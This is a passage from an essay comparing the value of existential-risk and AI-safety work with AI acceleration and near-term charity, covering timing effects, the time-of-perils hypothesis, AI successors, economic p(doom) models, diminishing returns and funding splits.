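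The timing effect differs because a year is a larger share of a shorter future. As in the earlier example, the table uses costs of $1 billion per basis point and $740 billion of AI spending for a year of progress. It assumes that life after advanced AI is far better than life now, and that bringing AI forward doesn't also bring forward later catastrophes.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected length of the future | Years of progress worth one percentage point of risk | $1 million of risk work relative to $1 million invested in AI, timing effect only |
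|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 years | 5 | 37 |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 | 740 |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 10,000 | 74,000 |

The ratio was 740 million with a ten-billion-year future. With a lasting risk of even 1 percent a century, it falls to something on the order of 1,000, before counting any effect of AI investment on risk.

### If the danger passes

Many longtermists expect existential risk to be high for a short period and then fall to a permanently low level. Thorstad considers this *time of perils* hypothesis the only viable way to reconcile a high risk today with the claim that reducing it has astronomical value.

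Suppose the risk is r this century and q in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth v/q, so cutting its risk by a fraction f is worth

fr × v/q.

If r is 20 percent and q is 0.01 percent, that is 2,000 times fv, but the multiple depends heavily on how soon the danger ends. If the 20 percent risk lasts for three centuries, including this one, the multiple is about 1,300. At 20 centuries it is about 30, and at 50 centuries it is barely above one, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

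Settling other planets and stars could lower the risk, since a local disaster would no longer kill everyone. Advanced AI could also lower it, because an aligned superintelligence might help humanity handle later dangers. Unlike surviving an asteroid, getting through the arrival of such an AI safely would then reduce many other risks.

Tarsney gives two reasons for caution about assuming that a civilisation spread across many stars would be safe. Nobody 200 years ago could have imagined most of the dangers that worry people today, so our inability to imagine what might destroy such a civilisation is weak evidence that nothing could. Existential risk also seems to have risen over the past century as technology advanced.

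Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false, but even a small chance that it is true can matter. A 1 percent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 percent after this century adds 20fv to the expected benefit, 20 times what the work would be worth if the risk never fell. One percent is also far above the probabilities that worry Tarsney.

### Which futures become more likely

Even if a vast future is possible, preventing extinction may do little to make it more likely. One effective altruist, who used to consider extinction-risk work astronomically cost-effective, now objects that the usual calculation misses this. Preventing extinction makes the worst futures less likely, but most of that probability may shift to futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which humanity dies out a little later.

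Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of extinction, a 79 percent chance of a modest future and a 1 percent chance of a vast one that holds nearly all the expected value. A programme removes one percentage point of extinction risk. If the other two futures become more likely in proportion to their probabilities, the vast one gains 0.0125 percentage points and the expected value of the future rises by 1.25 percent. If the vast future's probability rises by only a thousandth as much, each basis point of risk removed is also worth a thousandth as much. The objector suggests that the gain in probability might shrink exponentially as futures become more valuable, in which case vast futures would become almost no more likely.

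The main evidence that long-run effects fade is that nobody has measured a benefit to well-being that lasted more than a few centuries. The effects of health programmes, for instance, seem to disappear within decades. One critic replied that people are so bad at measuring very long-run effects that the lack of examples is weak evidence, and that it would be better to study how a particular effect might last.

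The same critic imagined a new danger with a 1 percent chance of ending the universe immediately and no other effect. Removing it would restore the original future, including its vast possibilities, and so raise the future's expected value by about 1 percent. The objector accepted this but doubted that anyone could remove such a danger at a reasonable cost, since risks should be harder to reduce when more is at stake.

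That may be true on average, but it is hard to see why it would be true of a particular risk. Stopping a pandemic doesn't become harder because the survivors' descendants might settle the galaxy. The critic also compared humanity's position to childbirth, which takes about a millionth of a person's life. Good medical care during those hours can still add decades, because a baby who survives birth usually lives for a long time.

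Thorstad and believers in a time of perils disagree about whether a civilisation that survives one danger goes on to last a long time. If the risk stays high, most of the rescued probability goes to futures that end soon afterwards, but if the risk falls, a large part goes to the vast futures. The objection is therefore strong for people who expect constant danger but gives others little independent reason to think that the benefit shrinks exponentially.

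### When both activities wash out

Greenblatt had dismissed the direct effect of acceleration as tiny. Barnett first replied that this compares the direct effect of one activity with the long-run effects of another, even though both activities have both kinds of effect.

In the near term, safety research makes AI more likely to treat people well, and acceleration brings new technology sooner. In the very long run, safety research might make AI more likely to share human values. Acceleration might lead to a larger population with lower incomes, which total utilitarians prefer to a small, rich one, all else equal. Barnett considers both long-run effects very speculative and would rather compare the near-term ones, where safety research has no clear advantage.

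Greenblatt agreed that nobody in the discussion had compared the long-run effects in detail, but thought that keeping humans in control while AI overtakes them would clearly have an enormous effect, for better or worse. Another participant accepted that people should expect effects to fade unless they have a reason to think otherwise, but saw a reason here. The first generation to build such AI, this participant argued, probably has far more influence over how many conscious AIs exist in a trillion years than the millionth generation does.

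Risk work can come out ahead even if its effects last far less than a trillion years. Suppose that removing one percentage point of risk has effects that last D years. By the arithmetic behind Bostrom's exchange rate, it is worth 0.01 × D years of progress, which is more than one year if D is over a century. At the same costs as before, a dollar of risk work beats a dollar of AI investment on timing alone if the effects last more than about 14 years. If they last a thousand years, the dollar of risk work is worth 74 times as much.

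Barnett's argument therefore rules out a ratio in the hundreds of millions unless someone can show that the effects of safety work last for an extremely long time. By this argument, the two activities are equal in value only for people who expect the effects of safety work to disappear within a few decades.

### If something else takes humanity's place

Barnett's second reply to Greenblatt was that AI takeover differs from an asteroid impact. An asteroid could leave Earth without any civilisation, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build one of their own. If their civilisation would be worth a fraction w of a human one, removing a percentage point of takeover risk is worth only

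0.01 × (1 − w)

of the human future. The benefit is a tenth as large if w is 0.9, and zero if w is one. If the AI civilisation would be better than the human one, preventing the takeover does harm in the long run, though the takeover could still be a disaster for everyone alive at the time.

Barnett has since argued that the usual case for delaying AI depends on an unstated preference for the human species. On this view, an AI takeover is more like one generation replacing another than like the end of all complex life. A utilitarian who cares equally about every conscious being shouldn't mind whether those beings are biological.

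Critics answered that Barnett had offered no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. They said AI systems would probably not care about the things people care about and might not be conscious. Barnett replied that there is just as little evidence that an AI civilisation would be worse, so people should suspend judgment.

Preventing takeover can still be valuable if we suspend judgment about w, the value of AI successors relative to humans. If w is equally likely to be zero or one, its expected value is one half, and preventing takeover is half as valuable as it would be if w were zero. The benefit disappears only if AI successors are as good as humans in expectation, for example if they are equally likely to be worthless or twice as good. But Barnett is right that few people have argued for a particular value of w.

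The choice of w makes less difference to the comparison with AI investment. If speeding up AI does harm by making a takeover more likely, that harm and the benefit of safety work are both multiplied by 1 − w, so the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio changes only when w is so close to one that the timing effect becomes important. Estimates of existential risk may also already account for w, since a takeover by worthy successors wouldn't be an existential catastrophe.

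Aliens might also create much of the value that humanity would have. According to one hypothesis, if humanity dies out, other civilisations will eventually reach most of the same resources and do 95 to 99 percent as much good with them. If they reached all of the resources, human extinction would lose only 1 to 5 percent of the future's value, and averting it would be 20 to 100 times less valuable than it seems. The accompanying estimate is that they would reach at least 84 percent. At 84 percent, extinction would lose 17 to 20 percent of the value, and averting it would be only five to six times less valuable than it seems.

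Both estimates are speculative. The 95 to 99 percent range largely reflects ignorance, since nobody has a strong reason to expect humans to be much better or worse than an average civilisation. The 84 percent estimate also depends on a disputed theory of rational choice.

If the hypothesis that other civilisations would replace humanity is roughly right, it reduces the value of preventing some dangers more than others. A pandemic that wiped out humanity would leave space for other civilisations to settle, but a misaligned AI might settle it first. In one calculation, which assumes a 50 percent chance that humanity aligns AI, an effort to prevent nuclear and biological extinction is 56 percent as valuable as an equal effort on alignment. That falls to 14 percent if other civilisations would make up 75 percent of the loss from such an extinction.

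### The comparison for people alive now

The case for speed is much stronger if only people alive today count. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In a population of eight billion, one percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all deaths, a year's delay would cause about as many deaths as 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is then worth about 15 months of progress, compared with 10 million years or more in Bostrom's 2003 essay.

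On the same figures, a million dollars of new capital that brings AI forward by 43 seconds would save about 84 lives. At $1 billion per basis point, a million dollars of risk work would save 800 lives in expectation, about 10 times as many. The ratio would be about 50 at the middle price for AI safety work, and at the high price the two would save nearly the same number of lives.

These figures leave out the extinction risk that comes with acceleration. If each year of acceleration adds one percentage point of extinction risk, those 43 seconds also cause about 108 expected deaths, which is more than they prevent. If each year adds only 0.01 percentage points, they cause about one expected death.

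The figure of 84 lives assumes that AI would end nearly all deaths. Most deaths today are from diseases linked to ageing, so AI would have to find a way to stop or reverse ageing, and the treatment would have to reach almost everyone. If there is a 10 percent chance of this, the investment saves about 8 lives in expectation, and cutting risk by a percentage point is worth 13 years of progress. At 1 percent, the investment saves less than one life, and the same cut in risk is worth 130 years.

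A slow rollout makes less difference than one might expect, because even if treatments took 20 years to reach everyone, a year's delay in AI would still postpone the date when everyone has them by a year. Medical progress that didn't depend on AI would matter more. Bostrom imagines people learning that ordinary medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then add no more to their risk of death than waiting less than 10 years does today.

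Counting deaths also treats the death of a 90-year-old and the death of a child as equal losses. That makes sense if AI would give both of them centuries more to live. If it wouldn't, most people who die during a delay lose a few years each, while extinction would take decades from the average person. The old and sick also gain more from an early arrival than the young and healthy, who can wait longer. Bostrom thinks concern for existing people alone could be one part of a more plausible view, but he doesn't present it as the correct view by itself.

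### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have framed the same choice as how much risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones considers in a 2024 paper how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the acceptable risk is much higher.

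*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) quantifies this sensitivity. In its model, a planner chooses between keeping humans in charge, with consumption growing by 1.75 percent a year and no risk from AI, and letting AI take over. If the AI is aligned, consumption grows much faster, but if it isn't, everyone dies immediately.

With takeover growth of 30 percent a year and future welfare discounted at 3 percent a year, the largest acceptable probability of extinction depends on a measure of risk aversion:

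| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

At a value of 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of welfare, so very fast growth can justify a very large gamble. Above 1, welfare approaches a ceiling. People who are already well off then have little to gain from even unlimited wealth, and a great deal to lose. Growiec and Prettner consider values above 1 more realistic and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. (In one sentence they give the middle figure as 0.0028 percent, but their own table and formula imply 0.28 percent.)

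The model's discount rate of 3 percent a year makes it a poor guide for longtermists. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept an AI that was certain to wipe out humanity, as long as it did so at least 196 years after taking over. Welfare that far away counts for less than a third of one percent as much as welfare today. At a discount rate of 1 percent, extinction would have to be at least 613 years away.

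The model also treats AI as a source of consumption and leaves out any effect on how long people live. This helps explain why Growiec and Prettner get a limit of 0.28 percent when Bostrom's simplest model for existing people gives 97 percent. Someone already comfortable may gain little from being a thousand times richer, but could gain a great deal from living another thousand years. So the economic models' answers also depend on whether AI is assumed to end deaths, and they change greatly when that assumption is added.

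Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, studies faster scientific progress in general and treats engineered pandemics as the main danger. In Clancy's preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If civilisation is certain to survive, faster science remains worthwhile unless the new dangers raise yearly mortality by more than about 0.15 percentage points. The available forecasts of that increase are well below this threshold.

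The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. Clancy uses forecasts from a tournament of experts on these dangers and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model that uses the experts' forecasts, faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. If the harm is proportional to the risk, the threshold would be about 14,000 years with the superforecasters' forecasts.

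Both thresholds are tiny compared with a future of a billion years, but not compared with the future in Thorstad's model. If extinction risk stays at 20 percent per century and value doesn't grow, the future is worth about 500 years of present welfare. That is enough to make faster science a mistake if the experts are right, but far too little if the superforecasters are right.

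## Whether modest ratios leave ordinary priorities in place

A ratio of 100 is tiny beside 10^30, but someone who only wants to maximise expected value would send the next dollar to the same place at either ratio, or even at a ratio of two. Whether the comparison adds up to normal therefore depends on what has to stay normal:

- *The size of the differences.* People usually assume that worthwhile activities differ in value by some ordinary amount, perhaps tens or hundreds of times. If the ratios really are modest, this assumption survives.
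- *The ranking.* Most people would probably put a children's hospital ahead of research on AI alignment. Any ratio above one in favour of the research reverses that order.
- *The division of resources.* Hospitals could keep most of their money even if alignment research came first, provided that extra money for the research soon achieved much less.
- *The rules of conduct.* People keep promises, don't steal and look after their own children, whatever the next dollar would do elsewhere.

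### How diminishing returns divide the money

A ratio describes the next dollar, so it changes as money moves. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending adds equal good, and one cause is 100 times as important as another. If each receives x million dollars, the important cause produces 100 ln x and the other produces ln x. The next million adds roughly

100/x in the important cause and 1/x in the other.

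When each cause has $10 million, the next dollar does 100 times as much good in the more important one. If funders raise that cause to $1 billion and leave the other at $10 million, the next million dollars adds 0.1 units of good in either, so donors have no reason to prefer one over the other. The cause that is 100 times as important should therefore get 100 times the money, while the other keeps about 1 percent of the total.

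Today's ratios also reflect how much each cause already receives. Suppose the next dollar does 100 times as much good in AI safety as in global health, but global health has 100 times the funding. With logarithmic returns, the two causes are then equally important, and the best split of total funding is half each.

Greaves and Tarsney apply logarithmic returns to the whole world economy. They assume that the world spends 0.001 percent of its GDP, or about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk, and that the only other use of money is present consumption. Let R be the good done by the next dollar of risk work, divided by the good done by a dollar given to someone who lives on $500 a year. Their assumptions imply that the best share of world GDP for risk work is

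R / (R + 4,000).

They calculate the cases where R is 10 and 10,000. The other rows of the table use the same formula.

| R | Best share of world GDP for risk work | Left for each person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | $12,470 |
| 100 | 2.4% | $12,200 |
| 1,000 | 20% | $10,000 |
| 10,000 | 71% | $3,570 |

At a ratio of 100, funding for risk work would grow about 2,400-fold, but people would give up only 2.4 percent of their consumption on average. At 1,000, they would give up a fifth, which few people would consider normal. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists put the ratio at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more, so longtermists could disagree about how to use most of the world's output.

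The model also assumes that everyone gets an equal share of what is left for consumption. For people in rich countries, living on about $12,000 would be a far bigger change than contributing 2.4 percent to risk work, and that change comes entirely from concern for the poor today.

The evidence for logarithmic returns is thin. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed them for the growth of scientific knowledge, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on long-run priorities, has argued that they hold approximately for problems of unknown difficulty, except at very low or very high spending. Greaves and Tarsney consider the case far from conclusive. Ord's *The Precipice* gives a rough target of spending 0.1 percent of GDP on existential risk, but in the model that share is best when R is only about 4. Someone who believes R is higher should either treat the target as a first step or expect returns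 to fall faster than logarithmically.

### A small donor and a large foundation

Diminishing returns give society a reason to spread its money across causes, but they give a small donor almost none. A gift of $10,000 to a cause that already receives $1 billion lowers the value of the next dollar by about a thousandth of one percent. As long as the next dollar is expected to do more good in one cause than in another, a donor who cares only about expected value should give the whole sum to the better one. A commenter on Davidmanheim's post argued similarly that effective altruism as a whole could focus entirely on the long term and still recommend that the world spend only 0.1 percent of GDP on it, because the movement doesn't control the world's GDP.

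A large foundation can run into diminishing returns on its own. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy, which he then ran, funded causes whose value depends on conflicting views about ethics and evidence. He guessed that in some of these causes, ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a foundation can divide ten units of money among ten worldviews, and the first unit of money does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 in each of the others. Putting all the money into the best does 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while putting one unit into each does 5 + 9 = 14.

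This example depends on the ratio being small. If the best worldview were 100 times as good, concentrating the money would achieve 200 and spreading it evenly only 109. The money could also be divided unevenly. On a smooth curve with the same diminishing returns, the best division gives the leading worldview about half the money when the ratio is 5 and about 99 percent when it is 100. Karnofsky accepted that the argument works only when the options have reasonably similar expected value.

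His other main argument gives a reason to treat other people's values fairly even if one's own calculation strongly favours a single cause. If people with different moral views negotiated before they knew which of them would be rich, they might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would fund everyone's most important causes, up to the point where returns diminish. On Karnofsky's numbers, a rich person who keeps the agreement loses about half of what they could have done for their own cause, and the other causes gain far more than that.

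Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still divides its money among causes. According to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion while rapidly expanding its work on AI. It also lowered its standard for global health and wellbeing. A dollar previously had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and now it has to do as much good as giving that person $1,000. GiveWell has lowered its standard too, and Coefficient Giving wants to move money between the two organizations until the next dollar does equal good at both.

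That is how diminishing returns should work, though Coefficient Giving made the increase mainly because it expects more money from donors in future. It also thinks that advanced AI, if it goes well, could make the world so rich that health charities need less help later, which is a reason to help them sooner. But it applies the equal standard only within health and wellbeing, and the announcement gives no exchange rate between a health grant and an AI grant. The split between the two is therefore little evidence of how Coefficient Giving would rank them.

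### Equal weights or a truce

In 2021 Davidmanheim proposed, very tentatively, that the near-term and long-term future should carry about equal weight. The exact split mattered less, since almost any serious weight on the far future would greatly increase spending on existential risk. If that weight were limited, a measure to reduce risk would also have to justify its cost to people alive today.

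Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, replied that this describes a truce between different parts of a person. One part cares about galaxies, another cares about ice cream, and neither should have to give way completely. He was content for people to devote 25, 50 or 75 percent of themselves to the long term, because the main alternative seemed to be tearing themselves apart with guilt and achieving little. But he saw no utilitarian defence of the truce, because if future lives count at all, their number makes the future matter far more than the present. A discount rate high enough to prevent this would also make an ice cream today worth more than a galaxy of happy beings in ten million years.

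Davidmanheim agreed that the proposal had come from intuition, but thought that fixed weights would at least give people consistent preferences. WilliamKiely defended similar behaviour on utilitarian grounds, arguing that enjoying an ice cream has trivial value compared with the future, but that people who deny themselves such things do less good work. Spending half of one's time and effort on oneself might therefore be best for the future. Davidmanheim objected that the case for personal happiness would then depend on the evidence, so if pain turned out to be more productive, people should choose pain under this theory.

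Wei Dai raised another difficulty with truces. The two parts of a person could both expect to gain from a bet on the size of the reachable universe, with the long-term part getting more influence if the universe is large and less if it is small. Once the person learned the answer, one part would have almost all the influence. Yudkowsky didn't expect that the parts of a human mind could keep such a bargain. The truce may survive only because people refuse that bet.

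Todd reported that even the most longtermist effective altruists typically wanted about 20 percent of the movement's resources to go to near-term work. Some longtermists supported such a split even though they didn't think near-term work could compete on its results. Habryka mainly wanted the movement to keep its implicit promises, and would have liked a separate longtermist community that had never made them. Alex HT valued near-term projects for their benefits to the movement, such as quick feedback that builds skills people may later use on long-run problems. If these are the only reasons for the split, a funder outside the movement has little reason to copy it.

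### Half the weight isn't half the money

Todd noticed that two proposals had become mixed up. One was to add near-term and long-term value with equal weights and do whatever scores best. The other was to spend half of one's resources on the best long-term project and half on the best near-term one. Elliott Thornley recalled a talk in which Ord showed that the two can lead to different choices. An invented example has three projects, with the benefits of giving each a million dollars scored on scales from 0 to 10.

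| Project | Long-term benefit | Near-term benefit | Equally weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: alignment research | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| B: pandemic preparedness | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C: bednets | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |

Someone who splits a million dollars between the best long-term project and the best near-term one funds A and C, and gets 5.5 of each benefit. Someone who maximises the weighted score puts everything into B and gets 7 of each, so in this case the split is worse for both the future and the present.

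If B didn't exist and A's long-term benefit were 11, A's score would be 6 and it would get the whole budget. Equal weights therefore split the budget equally only by coincidence, unless returns diminish. The result also depends on how one sets the scales. Davidmanheim wanted the entire future to have no more than half the weight, which is very different from counting each future life as half a life, because 10^14 future people would then still far outweigh the present.

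### A few special choices or nearly all of them

Most decisions don't involve giving money to whatever cause seems best. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two forms of longtermism that differ partly over how many decisions depend on the far future. *Minimal longtermism* holds that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. This can be true even if the far future is irrelevant to most other choices, and even if returns to this work fall so fast that spending less than 2 percent of world GDP on it is enough.

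*Expansive longtermism* makes three stronger claims: there are many very different ways to improve the far future a great deal, effects on the far future should decide nearly every choice that nearly everyone faces, and both claims will probably remain true for decades, even if more than half of world GDP goes to long-run causes. Greaves and Tarsney think expansive longtermism may be true but rests on much more speculative arguments. The usual calculations show only that some uses of unrestricted money are extremely good for the future, not that the future should decide everyday choices such as what to have for breakfast.

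One argument for considering the long-term future even when choosing breakfast is that breakfast affects it indirectly. A nutritious breakfast makes people more productive, which slightly raises economic growth, and an expensive one leaves them less to save. Growth, population, education and social norms probably all make some difference to the long run, and almost every choice affects at least one of them. Greaves and Tarsney call this argument, suggested by Cotton-Barratt, *many levers*. They find it suggestive but inconclusive, because the effects are so weak that they matter only if the stakes are astronomical. If the best existential-risk work beats near-term charity by only one or two orders of magnitude, a choice's near-term effects may well outweigh such weak long-term ones.

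Modest ratios are therefore less likely to change ordinary decisions than to change a donor's ranking of charities. With a ratio of 10^10, a far-future effect could shrink a billionfold and still be ten times as important as the near-term alternative, whereas with a ratio of 100, the near term takes priority once the effect shrinks more than a hundredfold.

Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, also argues that long-term effects should settle fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. One reason, according to a *Summary* of the paper, is that we may not be aware of the options with the best long-term effects. Longtermism could then be true of most choices in theory but false of most choices people actually make. In a talk on the same subject, Thorstad described the opposite extreme by quoting Cotton-Barratt's definition of strong longtermism as making all decisions according to their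 long-term effects. Greaves and MacAskill limit their own claim to the most important decisions.

### An investor, a donor and a government

Suppose someone with $10,000 in savings is deciding whether to buy existing shares in AI companies. In the earlier example, if 1 percent of the money reaches the companies and a year of faster progress adds one percentage point of risk, about $14 of existential-risk work offsets the harm. If 24 percent reaches them, it takes about $320. At a ratio of 100, $14 of risk work does as much good as $1,400 spent on another cause, so the harm isn't trivial. But the investor can choose shares for ordinary reasons, such as expected return and the danger of losing money, and then donate enough to offset the harm. Someone who won't donate has a stronger reason to choose different shares.

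Minimal longtermism applies to a donor who can give to any charity. Even at a modest ratio, effects on the far future determine where such a donor should give if they are impartial.

The effect on the rest of the donor's life depends on how they set their budget. Greaves and Tarsney imagine a woman who has promised half of what is left in her bank account each month to an organisation working to prevent engineered pandemics. A $4 coffee then costs that organisation $2, so every purchase matters for the far future. But a donor who made the same promise to a health charity would face nearly the same pressure. By Coefficient Giving's current standard, $2 for global health does as much good as $2,000 given to someone earning $50,000, which is far more than the value of a coffee. Fixing the size of the donation in advance solves the problem in both cases. In the 2021 discussion, one participant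 pointed out that Greaves and MacAskill's argument is about how to use a budget set aside for impartial good, and leaves open how large that budget should be.

For a government, the answer depends on what the official has the power to do. Those who set the overall budget can move money into pandemic preparedness or AI safety, and legislators can regulate dangerous technologies. A transport minister can't give the railway budget to AI researchers, because other parts of the government or the courts would stop the transfer.

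Transport could still affect the future through the economy. Suppose a new railway adds $1 million to the incomes of people who earn $50,000, and 0.001 percent of that, or $10, ends up in existential-risk work. If risk work is R times as good as Coefficient Giving's standard for health grants, the $10 is worth

10 × 1,000 × R = $10,000 × R

to people on that income. At a ratio of 10, this is a tenth of the railway's direct benefit. At 100 the two are equal, and at 10,000 the effect on risk work is 100 times as large. Even then, the minister might choose the same railway, since the one that adds most to incomes also adds most to risk work. The decision changes only if the long-term effects point the other way, for example because economic growth raises existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney aren't sure whether it does.

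If a government moved a large share of its budget to improving the long-term future, the result could be bleak or familiar. In the bleak version that Greaves and Tarsney describe, most people work on asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism and live on rice and beans, with hardly any healthcare or entertainment. In the familiar version, specialised work soon reaches diminishing returns, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are good government, education and a prosperous population, which people already want. Greaves and Tarsney find the bleak version somewhat less plausible, partly because so much sacrifice would lead to burnout and backlash. Which version is closer to the truth depends on how quickly specialised projects run out, and nobody has good estimates of that.

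### When small differences change behaviour

Tomasik accepts that donors should still pick the best charity, but gives several practical reasons to care how much better it is than the others. The fundraiser in his earlier example should choose $600 from other charities' supporters over $500 from new donors only if the favoured charity is more than six times as good as those other charities. Likewise, if an activist moves to a cause three times as good as their current one, the gain is two thirds of what it would be if they had previously done nothing.

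Tomasik also considers a donor who asks for advice but would find the most effective charity too strange. Suppose she has a 2 percent chance of accepting the strange recommendation and a 50 percent chance of accepting a conventional one. The conventional recommendation is better if the strange charity is less than 25 times as good. Similarly, someone who would be ten times as productive in a field they love should stay in it unless another field is more than ten times as important.

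Most of these reasons no longer apply at a ratio of 100. The fundraiser would gain by taking the other charities' donors, because $600 minus a loss worth $6 is more than $500. The activist's move would be worth 99 percent as much as recruiting someone idle, and the adviser should recommend the strange charity. Tomasik's advice about cooperating with other charities therefore works best within a field, where he expects differences of less than 5 or 10 times. He gives other reasons for restraint between fields. Charities that take each other's donors may provoke retaliation, and everyone may do better under a rule against doing so. People who talk about differences of thousands of times can also seem naive or arrogant to experienced observers.

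### Rules that don't depend on the ratio

Davidmanheim worried that strong longtermism could justify almost any atrocity for a minuscule reduction in long-term risk. Yudkowsky replied that this problem isn't specific to the long term. He argued that people have a rule against committing atrocities for a better future because the better future almost never arrives. Without that rule, even poor school lunches could justify kidnapping businessmen to pay for better ones.

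Simple arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's point that near-term causes can produce the same temptation. If a bednet charity saves a life for $5,000, stealing $1 million for it appears to save 200 lives. A person who refuses to steal for bednets has reasons that don't depend on how bednets compare with AI safety. The thief may be caught, may have misjudged the charity, and will make people less willing to trust anyone who raises money for it.

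Another participant, zdgroff, still saw a difference, because the benefits of better school lunches are limited and could never justify torturing hundreds of thousands of people, whereas the benefits of a vast future have no obvious limit. Modest ratios don't remove this worry, because a larger future raises the stakes of both activities without changing the ratio between them. But if all activities affect the far future, so does breaking a rule. The damage to trust and cooperation could also last, so a larger future increases the possible harm as well as the possible benefit.
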